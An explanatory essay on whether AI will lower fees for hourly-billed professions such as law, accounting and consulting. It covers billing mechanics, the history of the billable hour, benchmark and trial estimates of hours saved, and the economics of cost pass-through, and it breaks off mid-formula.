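# AI and the price of professional services billed by the hour: whether fees will fall, and how fast

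## Which professional services bill by the hour, and how does hourly billing work?

Lawyers, accountants, management consultants, engineers and IT contractors sell work that clients find hard to value before they have it, and sometimes even afterwards, so most of them charge for their time. The firm records the hours each person spends on a client's work and multiplies them by that person's rate, or it estimates how many hours the job will take and quotes one price for all of it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, software built on large language models has taken over parts of this work, such as first drafts, document review and routine code, and can do them in far fewer hours than a person.

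A ten-hour contract review billed at $600 an hour costs the client $6,000. If an AI tool cuts the work to five hours, the bill should fall to $3,000. Yet legal fees rose in 2026. According to the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026), hourly rates at the Am Law 100, the hundred US law firms with the highest revenue, grew 9.8% in the first quarter, and the hours that firms worked for clients also grew.

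The contradiction goes away when we separate four things that people call "fees": the hourly rate, the hours in a job, the price of the job, and the total revenue of the firm or profession. The hourly rate can rise while the price of a job falls, and the price of a job can fall while revenue grows.

### From the time sheet to the money

A billable hour is an hour that a firm charges to a client at an agreed rate. Lawyers usually log their time in six-minute units, with a line describing what they did. At the end of the month, the firm multiplies each person's hours by their rate to draft a bill. A partner reviews the draft and often removes, or "writes down", some of the time. Jia's *Beyond the Billable Hour* cites 2023 Thomson Reuters research in which the average partner wrote down more than 300 hours a year, worth nearly $190,000. The usual reasons were time spent learning an unfamiliar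 area of law, slow research, drafting, and corrections to the work of associates, the salaried lawyers below partner. The client may then strike out more charges or not pay part of the bill.

A lawyer's hour has three prices: the standard rate, which is the list price; the worked rate, which a particular client has negotiated; and the amount the firm eventually collects. The realisation rate is the share of the standard price of recorded time that the firm collects after discounts and write-offs. If the standard rate is $700, the client negotiates it down to $600, and the firm collects 90% of that, the firm receives $540, a realisation rate of 77%.

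Published realisation figures are often measured against the negotiated rate, which makes them look better. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), which draws on the accounts of 184 US firms, puts collections in 2025 at 90.3% of the negotiated value. Associates had the lowest realisation, at 85.6% on average. If AI software removes only the roughly one and a half hours in every ten that a partner would have cut from an associate's time anyway, the client's bill does not change.

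The quantities fit together in one identity:

revenue = number of jobs × hours per job × rate collected per hour

The price of a job is the hours worked times the rate collected per hour. This also holds for fixed fees if the rate is calculated as the fee divided by the hours the firm actually worked. The formula is true by definition and can't predict revenue, but it shows what a firm would need to maintain it. Suppose a firm does 200 jobs a year at ten hours each and collects $540 an hour, for revenue of $1.08 million. If a tool halves the hours per job, the firm must find 400 jobs, collect $1,080 an hour, or combine the two, such as 40% more jobs at a 43% higher rate, to keep the same revenue. Better realisation can't make up the difference, since going from 90% to 100% adds only 11%. Thomson Reuters doubts that higher rates alone can either, because clients aren't ready to see an associate's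 hour billed at $2,000, even if the associate now does in that hour what used to take ten.

A rise in total billable hours is poor evidence that AI is saving no time on each job, because the total also depends on the number of jobs. Thomson Reuters reports total billable hours as "demand". In 2025, demand at the average firm grew 1.9% and worked rates grew 7.3%, so the value of the time that firms recorded rose by about 9.3%. If AI had cut the hours in the average job by 10% while clients brought in 13% more jobs, demand would still have risen by 1.7%.

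These firms profit from leverage, the number of junior staff per partner, because they bill junior staff's time at more than it costs. Suppose an associate bills 1,900 hours a year, within the range of 1,700 to 2,300 that the ABA Journal gives for American attorneys, and the firm collects $450 for each hour, or $855,000 in total. If salary and overheads come to $450,000, the partners keep $405,000, and a partner with four such associates gets $1.62 million before billing any time personally. Consulting firms have the same structure and call it a pyramid. A tool that does junior work cuts the hours on which the partners earn this margin, so a firm's revenue and profit may not change by the same percentage.

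### Charging for something other than the hour

Consultants and IT contractors bill the same way lawyers do, but they call it "time and materials." The client pays for the hours or days worked, plus expenses.

A fixed fee (also flat fee, or lump sum) is a price that the two sides agree in advance, whatever time the job takes. The seller takes on the risk of an overrun and keeps the gain from finishing early. Sellers usually set the price by estimating the hours for each grade of staff, applying the rates, and adding a margin for error. Law firms complain to Thomson Reuters that clients' procurement teams divide the fixed price by the estimated hours and compare the result with last year's rates. Where that happens, the fixed fee still depends on estimated hours, and it will fall when both sides lower the estimate.

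Profit margins are consistent with firms still basing fixed prices on hours. Rocketlane, a software vendor, reports margins of 36.4% on time-and-materials projects and 37.2% on fixed-price ones in its summary of SPI Research's annual benchmark of professional services firms. The gap might be wider by now if firms set fixed prices independently of hours. This is weak evidence, though, because competition could push the two margins together however firms set their prices.

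In the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, Niebles, a strategist at the software company Unit4, distinguishes two other methods, unit billing and outcome-based pricing. Unit billing charges for each item delivered, such as a payslip, a support ticket or a page. Outcome-based pricing ties the fee to a measured result that the client values, such as a cost saving, a shorter delivery cycle, or an endpoint that a clinical trial has to reach. The firm controls how many items it delivers but only partly controls the result, which can delay when it records revenue. Under the main accounting standards, a firm may count an outcome fee as revenue only when it is highly probable that it will not have to return the money. It can therefore do the work and pay its staff in one year but record no revenue from that work until the next.

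The oldest outcome-based price in the professions is the contingent fee, where a claimant's lawyer takes a share of the award and gets nothing if the claim fails. Under a subscription or retainer, the client pays a fixed sum each month for access to the firm, and the parties may or may not track the time used. American lawyers call any fee other than a plain hourly bill an "alternative fee arrangement".

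### How American lawyers came to bill by the hour

Hourly billing dates from about the 1960s. *AI Is Killing the Billable Hour* (Brown, 2026) describes the earlier invoice, which often carried a single line, "for professional services rendered", and a sum. The lawyer typically set that sum after the matter ended, by reviewing the file and weighing how hard the work had been, how it had turned out and what it was worth to the client. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, also lists fee schedules from courts and bar associations among the things that determined lawyers' charges before the 1960s. A county bar would publish minimum prices for common jobs, and its members kept to them.

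In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a minimum fee schedule in Fairfax County, Virginia, was illegal price-fixing under the Sherman Antitrust Act. The schedule covered, among other things, the title examinations that home buyers need. The decision is popularly credited with ending the use of such schedules. In the ABA Journal's version, lawyers and clients used them to settle fees until *Goldfarb*, and the billable hour became the standard afterwards.

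The dates do not fit that explanation, because the fullest account, the American Bar Association's *ABA Commission on Billable Hours Report* (2002), dates hourly billing at most mid-sized and large firms to the late 1960s or earlier, several years before the ruling. It describes a change that came from inside the firms. Some lawyers began by noting their time inside a file folder so that they could remember at the end what they had done. Timekeeping became routine in the 1950s and 1960s, with encouragement from consultants who told law firms that lawyers with accurate time records made more money. Rimon's *The Life and Death of the Billable Hour* also describes time recording as spreading first as a management tool that let partners see who was busy, but it dates the move to charging clients by the hour to after 1975.

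Clients also pushed firms toward hourly billing. Companies were building up their own legal departments, and in-house lawyers needed more than a one-line invoice to defend the legal budget. Jia, following James W. Jones, a Thomson Reuters historian of the profession, considers this the main cause and dates the change to the 1970s, with hourly billing a sideline before then. Thomson Reuters itself says the method has been dominant since the 1950s. Nobody seems to have counted invoices at the time, so the twenty-year gap is not very surprising. Most likely, firms first kept time sheets for their own purposes, then found that corporate clients would accept them as an explanation of the bill, and were well into the switch to hourly billing when *Goldfarb* removed one of the alternatives. The fee schedule in that case set prices for routine household work, which was never the main business of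 the large firms that switched first.

Once firms billed by the hour, they began to forecast income as expected hours times rates, less an allowance for write-offs and bad debts. They could grow by raising rates or billing more hours, and during the 1970s and 1980s they did both. When competition made it harder to raise rates in line with costs, firms turned to billing more hours. Targets for associates' hours became commitments, which in the American Bar Association's view reached unreasonable levels at many firms in the 1990s.

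The 2002 report criticized hourly billing, and one of its complaints resembles current concerns about AI. New technology, then ordinary office computing, let lawyers finish work in fewer hours, but competition in many markets stopped them from raising rates to pay for it. Efficient firms therefore had higher costs and fewer hours to bill, so they pressed their lawyers to find more billable work.

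Hourly billing survived even though no rule required it. The American Bar Association's model rule on fees, which also governs what lawyers may charge for hours in which AI did much of the work, lists time and labour alongside the difficulty of the questions, the customary local fee, the sum at stake, the result and the lawyer's reputation. The commission's explanation is partly that the value of legal work is hard to know. If a firm charges $21,000 for obtaining a permit to discharge waste water, neither side can say confidently that the permit was worth that much, over what period, or on what assumptions. Hours can at least be counted, and billing by them avoids an argument. A company lawyer can accept "six hours" or query it line by line, whereas a claim that the work "was worth $1,500 to you" invites a quarrel about value that neither party wants. Hourly billing is also easy to start,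 because nobody has to negotiate a price before the work begins. It is profitable for firms as well, and the commission compared it to a cost-plus contract, under which a seller has little reason to hurry.

It also found that clients and firms each wanted the other to propose new terms first. Thomson Reuters describes the same standoff in 2026, with legal departments waiting for firms to propose prices that reflect AI, and firms saying that clients convert every proposal back into an hourly rate.

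### What each profession charges for

Hours matter in nearly all of the professions below, but they enter the price at different points.

| Service | Usual pricing unit | Is a fixed fee an hours estimate in disguise? |
|---|---|---|
| Law for companies | Hour | Mostly yes |
| Law for individuals | Share of the award for claimants; flat fee for routine divorces and most criminal defence | Flat fees: loosely, through the going rate. Contingent fees: no |
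| Audit | Annual fee, which the two sides agree in advance | Yes: planned hours for each grade of staff |
| Tax | Return, or hour for advice | Yes for returns: typical hours for that kind of return |
| Management consulting | Project or phase; day rate for smaller firms | Yes: team size × weeks × rates |
| IT services | Hour or day; unit such as a seat or ticket; project | Yes for projects; often for units too |
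| Engineering | Hour, often with a ceiling; lump sum | Yes |
| Architecture | Percentage of construction cost; lump sum; hour | Lump sum: yes. Percentage: no |
| Advertising agencies | Monthly retainer or project fee | Mostly yes: share of each employee's year |
| Translation | Word | Indirectly, through words per day |
| Therapy | Session | No: the session is itself a length of time |
| Tutoring | Hour | No, for the same reason |

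Law has the best figures on hourly billing. Thomson Reuters reports that 90% of legal spending runs through standard hourly arrangements. The number comes from Legal Tracker, software that companies use to receive and check invoices from outside counsel, though writers on the subject now repeat it as a fact about the whole American legal market. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2025 Legal Department Operations Index* (2025) describes the data as coming from more than 1,500 corporate law departments, so it leaves out people who hire a lawyer for themselves, who often pay in other ways. LSU Law's *Paying for Legal Services* notes that claimants' lawyers usually take a contingent fee, while fixed fees are common in routine divorces and in most criminal defence, where the lawyer asks for the money first because a client who loses has little reason to pay. Departments that buy software for checking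 time entries may also buy more of their legal work by the hour than others do. The 90% is a good figure for large companies and their law firms, but it is probably too high for the profession as a whole.

Harbor, a consultancy to law departments, finds that 76% of them use alternative fee arrangements, up from 70% a year earlier. This can be consistent with Thomson Reuters' 90% figure for hourly billing, because Harbor counts departments and Thomson Reuters counts dollars. A company that buys its trademark filings at a flat price and everything else by the hour is included in Harbor's 76%, but almost all of its spending falls within the hourly 90%. Brown reports from a 2025 survey of US firms that flat fees are the most popular alternative and that lawyers use them mainly for routine or standard matters. The hours for such work are also the easiest to estimate.

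Accounting firms usually agree an annual audit fee with a large client rather than billing purely by the hour. The firm bases the fee on the hours it plans for partners, managers and juniors, and asks for more if the company's books turn out to be disorganized. Many practices charge for tax returns by the type of return, but accountants bill for tax advice much as lawyers bill for legal advice.

In management consulting, the client commonly sees one price for a phase of work, say eight weeks of a small team. That price is a multiple of people and weeks, and an experienced buyer can quickly break it down. The industry talks a great deal about charging for results instead, but *方法论没有死，价格死了* (李, 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that outcome-based pricing in consulting is still an experiment at the top of the market. It cites widely repeated figures from elsewhere that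 76% of corporate buyers are open to such pricing, only 5% have signed such a contract, and it brings in on average 3% of professional services revenue, with a median of zero.

The 76% and the 5% come from *CX buyers want outcome-based pricing, yet their contracts still pay for effort*, published in 2026 by HFS Research, an analyst firm that follows outsourcing. "CX" is customer experience, which includes call centres and chat support, so the figures don't cover contracts with strategy consultants. Time and materials was the main contract type for 36% of clients, and unit prices for another 36%. Hybrids made up 13%, and outcome-based pricing, managed services and "other" had 5% each. HFS Research classes unit prices as payment for inputs, as it does hourly rates, because the units are largely agents, seats and the minutes an agent spends on a call. On that reading, over 70% of the contracts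 pay for effort.

The 3% figure is harder to verify. 李 attributes it to the Technology & Services Industry Association (TSIA), citing an article from the software company Teamwork.com. TSIA's members are largely technology companies whose service teams install and configure the companies' own products. TSIA's *The State of Professional Services 2026* (2026) reports only that value-based and outcome-based prices account for "a small share" of services revenue, which could mean 3% or 8%. The two sources support the claim that outcome-based pricing is rare in technology services and customer support, but neither gives a share for management consulting firms such as McKinsey.

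Forrester's *Which Technology Service Providers Are Strategic To The Enterprise?* projects that firms will spend $1.6 trillion a year on technology services worldwide by 2028. TSIA's *Professional Services 2.0* (2026) describes the traditional model as a combination of time-and-materials pricing, a pyramid of staff and close monitoring of utilisation, the share of paid working time that a firm can bill. In 2021 HFS Research found that most contracts for building and maintaining business software still used time and materials, fixed fees or charges per unit of resource.

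In Forrester's survey of 2,078 people who buy such services, more than half use outcome-based pricing and 46% use fixed-price contracts. Most of the gap between "more than half" and 5% probably comes from a difference in what the surveys measured. Forrester's figure would include a buyer with forty suppliers who pays just one of them a bonus for hitting a target, while HFS Research looked at the main form of contract. Pricing methods also overlap in HFS Research's *AI is exposing the illusion of control in RCPG effort-based pricing*, which covers a small sample of 20 retail and consumer-goods executives. In that sample, 67% of contracts relied materially on headcount or effort and 58% on fixed fees. These shares add up to well over 100%, which means many contracts must do both. For example, a fixed monthly price for a team of thirty engineers is both a fixed fee and a headcount price.

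Engineers, like lawyers, bill by the hour, though often with a cap on the total, or charge a lump sum calculated from hours. Architects sometimes do the same, but they also have a tradition of charging a percentage of the construction cost, which does not depend on the hours they work. If software halves the time it takes to produce the drawings, a fee of 8% of construction cost stays the same until clients start to bargain over the percentage.

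Advertising agencies used to earn a commission, customarily 15%, on the media space they bought for clients, which also had nothing to do with hours. Most have since moved to retainers and project fees. An agency calculates a monthly retainer by listing who will work on the account and for what share of the year, adding overheads and a margin to the cost of that time, and dividing by twelve. Advertising has therefore moved towards charging for time, while other professions talk of moving away from it.

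Translators charge by the word, which is a unit of output, so a client doesn't need to know how long the work took. But translators set their price per word with a day's earnings in mind. Someone who translates 2,500 words a day and wants to earn $300 will charge 12 cents a word. If a machine's first draft lets the same person finish 5,000 words a day, they earn $600 at the old price, and the client has good reason to ask for 6 cents. Per-word pricing delays the effect of faster work on the bill, and the length of the delay depends on what clients know and how many other translators have the same tool.

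Therapists and tutors also charge by time, but unlike lawyers' clients, their clients are buying the time itself. A therapist who cut a fifty-minute session to twenty-five minutes would be giving the client less. AI may take over the notes and lesson plans, but clients never paid for those by the hour. If AI lowers prices in these trades, it will be because some people use the software instead of a therapist or tutor.

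## How many hours does AI save on a whole piece of professional work?

Apart from therapists and tutors, most of these professionals base their prices on the hours a job takes, either directly or through an estimate. How far their fees can fall therefore depends partly on how many hours AI saves on the whole job. People usually quote savings for single tasks, such as a first draft that took an afternoon and now takes five minutes. The proportional saving on the whole job is smaller because AI speeds up only some of the work and somebody has to check its output.

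Suppose a job takes 100 hours, half of them spent on research, document review and first drafts. With an AI tool, the team does that work five times faster, so those 50 hours become 10, but checking the output adds another 10. The other 50 hours, spent on things like client calls, negotiation and deciding what to advise, don't change. The job now takes 70 hours, a saving of 30%, though the client's fee may not fall by the same proportion.

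In general, let s be the share of the original hours that the tool speeds up, k the number of times faster that work goes, and v the extra checking time as a share of the original hours. Then

hours after ÷ hours before = 1 − s + s/k + v

For the example, this gives 1 − 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. Without the v, the formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

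| Case | s | k | v | Hours left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 70 |
| The work goes 10 times faster | 0.5 | 10 | 0.10 | 65 |
| The work goes 100 times faster | 0.5 | 100 | 0.10 | 60.5 |
| Checking takes half as long | 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 | 65 |
| The tool handles more of the job | 0.7 | 5 | 0.14 | 58 |
| The tool handles nearly all of it, with little checking | 0.9 | 100 | 0.05 | 16 |
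| Checking takes four times as long | 0.5 | 5 | 0.40 | 100 |

The example job can't fall below 60 hours, however fast the tool gets, unless the tool's share of the work (s) or the checking time (v) changes. In this example, halving the checking time saves as much as doubling the tool's speed (k). The tool saves time only if v is less than s(1 − 1/k), or 40 hours here. Checking also tends to grow with the amount of work the tool does, so the row where the tool handles 70% of the job uses the example's ratio of 12 minutes of checking for every original hour. On matters where the client forbids AI, s is zero.

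Some of the extra work is done outside the job itself. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes a tool at the bank Morgan Stanley that produces a meeting summary, a draft email and updated client records in seconds, work that used to take an adviser thirty minutes. To support the tool, the bank runs data pipelines and risk controls and has an oversight group drawn from several disciplines. A law firm with a similar tool has to pay for similar people, but it would normally treat their time as overhead, so the formula overstates what the firm as a whole saves.

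### How much legal work AI can complete

Tests of AI models on legal tasks give some idea of s and v. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) collects the main ones. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey, tests models on whole pieces of legal work and grades each piece against a list of criteria. In May 2026 the best model fully passed about 7% of the tasks, and by October the best model passed 25%. In a separate June evaluation of 1,251 matters in 24 areas of law, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met about 83% of the individual criteria.

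Much of the gap between those numbers comes from the scoring. A model gets a full pass only if it meets every criterion, so a memo that gets nineteen points right but overlooks a filing deadline scores zero. If a model had an independent 83% chance of meeting each criterion, it would pass a task with ten criteria 16% of the time and a task with twenty 2% of the time. Errors probably cluster in the harder matters, which would make actual pass rates higher than this calculation gives.

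By the same arithmetic, a model would jump from 7% to 25% if it improved from about 88% to 93% on each of twenty independent criteria per task. That nearly halves its errors, which is a lot for five months, but it doesn't make the model three and a half times as useful to a lawyer.

Neither score is a percentage of hours saved. A draft that meets 83% of the criteria can save a lot of writing, but the lawyer doesn't know which criteria it misses and has to check all of it against the documents. Even if a quarter of the drafts are perfect, nobody knows in advance which ones. Checking time probably won't fall much until perfect drafts are common enough for firms to rely on spot checks.

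Models do better on narrower legal questions. On LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, top accuracy rose from roughly 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026. On Legal Research Bench, which also requires every criterion to be met, the top score rose from 48% in July to 55% in October.

Zhang and his co-authors also cite three tests from micro1, the company that employs them. Yang led the development of all three. The best models earned 58% of the available credit on contract review, 51% on long legal matters and 50% on negotiating contract edits, and no model fully completed any of the long matters. A company that publishes hard tests has some interest in models scoring poorly on them, but the Harvey results are consistent with these scores, and a separate evaluator, Vals AI, ran the October round.

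The ranking of areas of law by exposure to AI changes from one test to another. In the June evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on intellectual property (86%) than on real estate (80%), but on micro1's contract test, models did better on commercial leases than on intellectual property licences. The share s depends on which tasks a job contains, and a label like "patent work" covers too many different tasks to determine s.

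### Professional work beyond law

The broadest comparison of AI with human professionals is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks come from the real work of people with an average of 14 years' experience, across 44 occupations. Experts compared the model's output with a human professional's. According to the first version of the paper (2025), the average task takes an expert seven hours, and some take several weeks.

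In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of blind comparisons, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). The leading models also finished the tasks about a hundred times faster. At that speed a seven-hour task takes about four minutes, but the time saved is much smaller because a professional has to check the output and redo the task if it isn't good enough. Suppose checking takes an hour and redoing the task takes the full seven. If the output is good enough 47.6% of the time, the task takes 4.7 hours on average, about a third less than without AI. At 80%, it would take 2.4 hours, nearly two thirds less. These estimates assume that the professional always judges the output correctly and never salvages part of a bad draft.

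The 47.6% figure is more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since. In February, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an implied win rate of about 70% against GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship from two months earlier. That result comes from a variant of the test that compares models only with each other, so it can't show how often the newer models reach a professional's standard.

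On harder material the models still fail most of the time. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested them in 11 fields, including law and finance, and the best scored 12% at the start of November. They designed the test to be at the frontier of what models can do, and chose fields where they expect the most capable models to be worth the most money. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, but that method seems better suited to a question about ordinary billable work. A low score on exceptionally difficult tasks is weak evidence of how models would do on a routine audit file.

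OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises the company's November models with the phrase "Professional outputs that match industry standards". The research group Epoch AI tried GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and four other models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Work below that standard can still save time, but somebody has to finish it.

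The nonprofit evaluator METR measures how long a task a model can handle. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans take to complete software tasks that a model solves half the time. In METR's first data, from March 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. A summary of the update, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), gives a doubling time of four months.

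A model with a 20-hour horizon would not save 20 hours, since by definition it fails half of the tasks of that length. The horizon figures are also less certain than the trend. METR discloses that, for the version of the test it used in January, staff had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 20-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours.

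METR's own results also suggest that models are weaker on work that can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models are improving even on this kind of work, with the newest ones "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data from inside AI companies, at a stricter 80% success rate. Naam calculates that extrapolating from METR's tasks gives horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI found on its own staff's work, and 41 times longer than Google found. Naam is a commentator arguing a case, but the direction of the gap fits METR's findings on judgement.

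This probably matters more for some professions than others. An IT contractor can run automated tests on much of the code a model writes, which keeps v low as s grows. A consultant advising a company on whether to buy a competitor has no such test and may not know for years whether the advice was good.

### Trials that timed people at work

Converting a benchmark score into hours saved requires several assumptions. It is better to time people doing the same work with and without the tool, including the time they spend checking its output.

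*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 66 law students reviewed lawsuits brought by companies that had bought people's debts and were suing to collect them. A court can enter a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit, and the students had to decide whether each case file, about 55 pages on average, met the legal requirements for one. Some worked alone, and others had an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and cited the passages supporting it. Those with the assistant were 25.9% faster on the average requirement and 6.0% more accurate. The time saving reached 34% on requirements that took a lot of searching through documents.

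The time AI saves depends on the form of the help. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students either AI summaries of legal complaints or the complaints themselves with AI highlighting. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Worledge and her colleagues note in their review of earlier trials that summaries alone saved no time, probably because careful readers go back to the original anyway and end up reading both.

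For drafting, an early randomised trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 59 law students access to GPT-4 and found large gains in speed with little change in quality. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools by giving upper-level law students Vincent AI (which bases its answers on legal sources it looks up), OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI. 127 students took part, according to BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), describes the six tasks as typical work for a junior associate. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of them.

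A 130% rise in productivity is equivalent to a 57% saving in time, because someone who produces 2.3 times as much per hour needs 1/2.3 of the time for the same output. A 50% rise is equivalent to a 33% saving. These figures may overstate the time saved, because both tools also made the work significantly better, and a measure of productivity can include quality as well as speed.

These trials mostly measure the time saved on the part of a job done with the tool. The students received a ready-made task and the documents they needed, and they didn't have to call clients or wait for colleagues. If such tasks make up half the hours of a real job, a 26% saving on them reduces the job's total hours by 13%, and a 57% saving reduces them by about 28%.

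The 100-hour example therefore assumes a slightly larger saving than these trials found. Its 50 hours of AI-assisted work fall to 20, including checking, a saving of 60%. That seems reasonable for late 2026, since GPT-4 and o1-preview are now old models, but it isn't a measured average. It's also unclear how the results from students apply to experienced lawyers, who would spot errors faster but also need less time to do the work by hand. Accountants and consultants have a different mix of tasks, such as testing samples of transactions or interviewing a client's staff, so their savings need to be measured separately.

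### What firms and software vendors report

The larger estimates come mostly from people selling a tool or promoting a firm. Best Law Firms' *Law Firm AI ROI* repeats an example from Harvard's Center on the Legal Profession in which an AI system cut an associate's time to respond to a complaint from 16 hours to three or four minutes, making the task about 270 times faster. But if the response took 16 hours of a 100-hour lawsuit, the system could save at most 16% of the total hours, and two hours of checking by a partner would reduce that to 14%.

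The law firm Ashurst ran its own trials between November 2023 and March 2024. It reported time savings of 80% on drafting UK corporate filings, 59% on industry research reports and 45% on first drafts of legal briefings, according to City A.M.'s *Landmark report reveals GenAI's time-saving impact on legal work*. These figures cover selected tasks, and the firm chose which to publish.

Surveys that ask about a whole working week find much smaller savings. Everlaw, which sells software for searching legal documents, published one in 2025 under the headline *Lawyers Report Saving up to 32.5 Working Days per Year*. Nearly half of the respondents said that generative AI saved them one to five hours a week, which is 2.5% to 12.5% of a 40-hour week. The 32.5 days in the headline apply only to someone who saves five hours in all 52 weeks. Nobody timed the respondents, and they may not have counted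 time spent correcting drafts. Still, the top of the range is close to the 13% that the default judgment trial would imply for a job in which half the work is of the kind it tested.

People can also save time on each task without working any less. *Legal AI is embedding fast* describes a survey of Harvey's customers in which 80% of firms said they could deliver work faster when they used Harvey on a matter. But interviews with the same customers suggested that lawyers were not working fewer hours. A Thomson Reuters column on research from Berkeley describes a cycle in which people who finish sooner take on a wider range of tasks, which then creates more work.

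The formula assumes that the job stays the same size, but people have a reason to do more when the work takes less time. In the example, if the team used half of the 30 hours it saved to search more documents and test more arguments, the job would take 85 hours. Jobs could grow in this way at the Los Angeles court in the default judgment study, where attorneys have an average of about four minutes for each case, while the research assistants who audited the files needed 14. Several of the court's judges are already considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence, even though it would make each review by hand take longer.

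## When a job takes fewer hours, does the client pay less?

If the team doesn't fill the saved time with extra work, the example job falls from 100 hours to 70. Who benefits at first depends on the contract. A client who pays $400 an hour gets a bill for $28,000 instead of $40,000. A client who agreed to a fixed fee of $40,000 still pays $40,000, and the firm keeps the whole saving until the two sides renegotiate. A firm that bills by the hour can also raise its rate. It would have to charge about $571 an hour, 43% more, to bring the bill for 70 hours back to $40,000.

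Lawyers can't keep their bills up by charging for hours nobody worked. The Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), which the state's Supreme Court approved, repeats the rule that an hourly fee must be based on the time spent. But under the opinion, a lawyer may charge the same non-hourly fee as before AI shortened the work, if the fee is reasonable given factors such as skill and results. So a Virginia lawyer whose bill for an hourly job has just fallen by $12,000 can quote a flat $40,000 for the next one, if that fee is reasonable.

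The client can refuse. When a contract ends or a firm announces next year's rates, the price depends on what the client knows about the work, where else it could take the job, and whether other firms have the same tool.

### How much of the firm's saving reaches the price

Pass-through is the change in price divided by the change in the seller's cost that caused it. Suppose each hour costs the firm $200 and a job goes from 100 hours to 70, so its cost falls from $20,000 to $14,000. If the price then falls by $6,000, pass-through is one.

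| Case | Client pays | Per hour worked | Left for the firm after its costs | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, 100 hours | $40,000 | $400 | $20,000 | |
| Fixed fee, not renegotiated | $40,000 | $571 | $26,000 | 0 |
| Monopolist, straight-line demand | $37,000 | $529 | $23,000 | 0.5 |
| Competing firms, one-for-one | $34,000 | $486 | $20,000 | 1 |
| Monopolist, constant elasticity of 2 | $28,000 | $400 | $14,000 | 2 |
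| Hourly bill at the old rate | $28,000 | $400 | $14,000 | 2 |

If a firm charges $400 for an hour that costs it $200 and keeps that rate, each hour cut from a job saves the client $400, twice what the firm saves. The firm loses $200 of margin. If the job takes 30% fewer hours, the firm could pass on its whole cost saving and still raise its hourly rate by 21%, to $486. A higher hourly rate is therefore weak evidence that a firm is keeping the savings.

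The $6,000 is also less certain than it looks, because associates are on salary. The firm saves money only if they spend the 30 hours on other paying work, or if it eventually employs fewer of them. Until then, a firm that bills by the hour loses $12,000 of revenue while its payroll stays the same.

One-for-one pass-through is what we'd expect from many competing firms that all get the same saving. A firm that tried to keep the $6,000 would lose the job to another that asked for slightly less, and the undercutting would stop when the price reached $34,000. (The remaining $20,000 stands for what a firm needs to pay its partners and stay in business.) This assumes that firms can take on more work at the same cost per job. If partners' time is scarce, a lower price attracts jobs that nobody has time to supervise, and pass-through is lower. The formula for a competitive market is

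pass-through = 1 ÷ (1 + elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of supply)

so if demand and supply respond equally to price, only half of the saving reaches the client.

A monopolist may cut its price to sell more, even with no rival to undercut it. Suppose one with a straight-line demand curve sells 20 jobs at $40,000 each and gains one more for every $1,000 it takes off the price. If its cost per job falls from $20,000 to $14,000, it would earn a profit of $520,000 either by leaving the price alone (20 jobs at a profit of $26,000 each) or by passing on the full $6,000 saving (26 jobs at a profit of $20,000 each). It would earn the most, $529,000, by passing on half the saving and charging $37,000, which sells 23 jobs at a profit of $23,000 each.

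With a constant elasticity of 2, halving the price quadruples the number of jobs. The monopolist's best price is twice its cost, so when its cost per job falls from $20,000 to $14,000, its price falls from $40,000 to $28,000. The monopolist sells about 41 jobs instead of 20 and earns about $571,000, compared with $520,000 if it held its price. The client pays the same as under hourly billing at the old rate, because both prices are a fixed multiple of cost.

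Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, give a general formula that covers these cases. When the cost of an extra job is constant, and so is the degree of market power, it reduces to

pass-through = 1 ÷ (1 + θκ)

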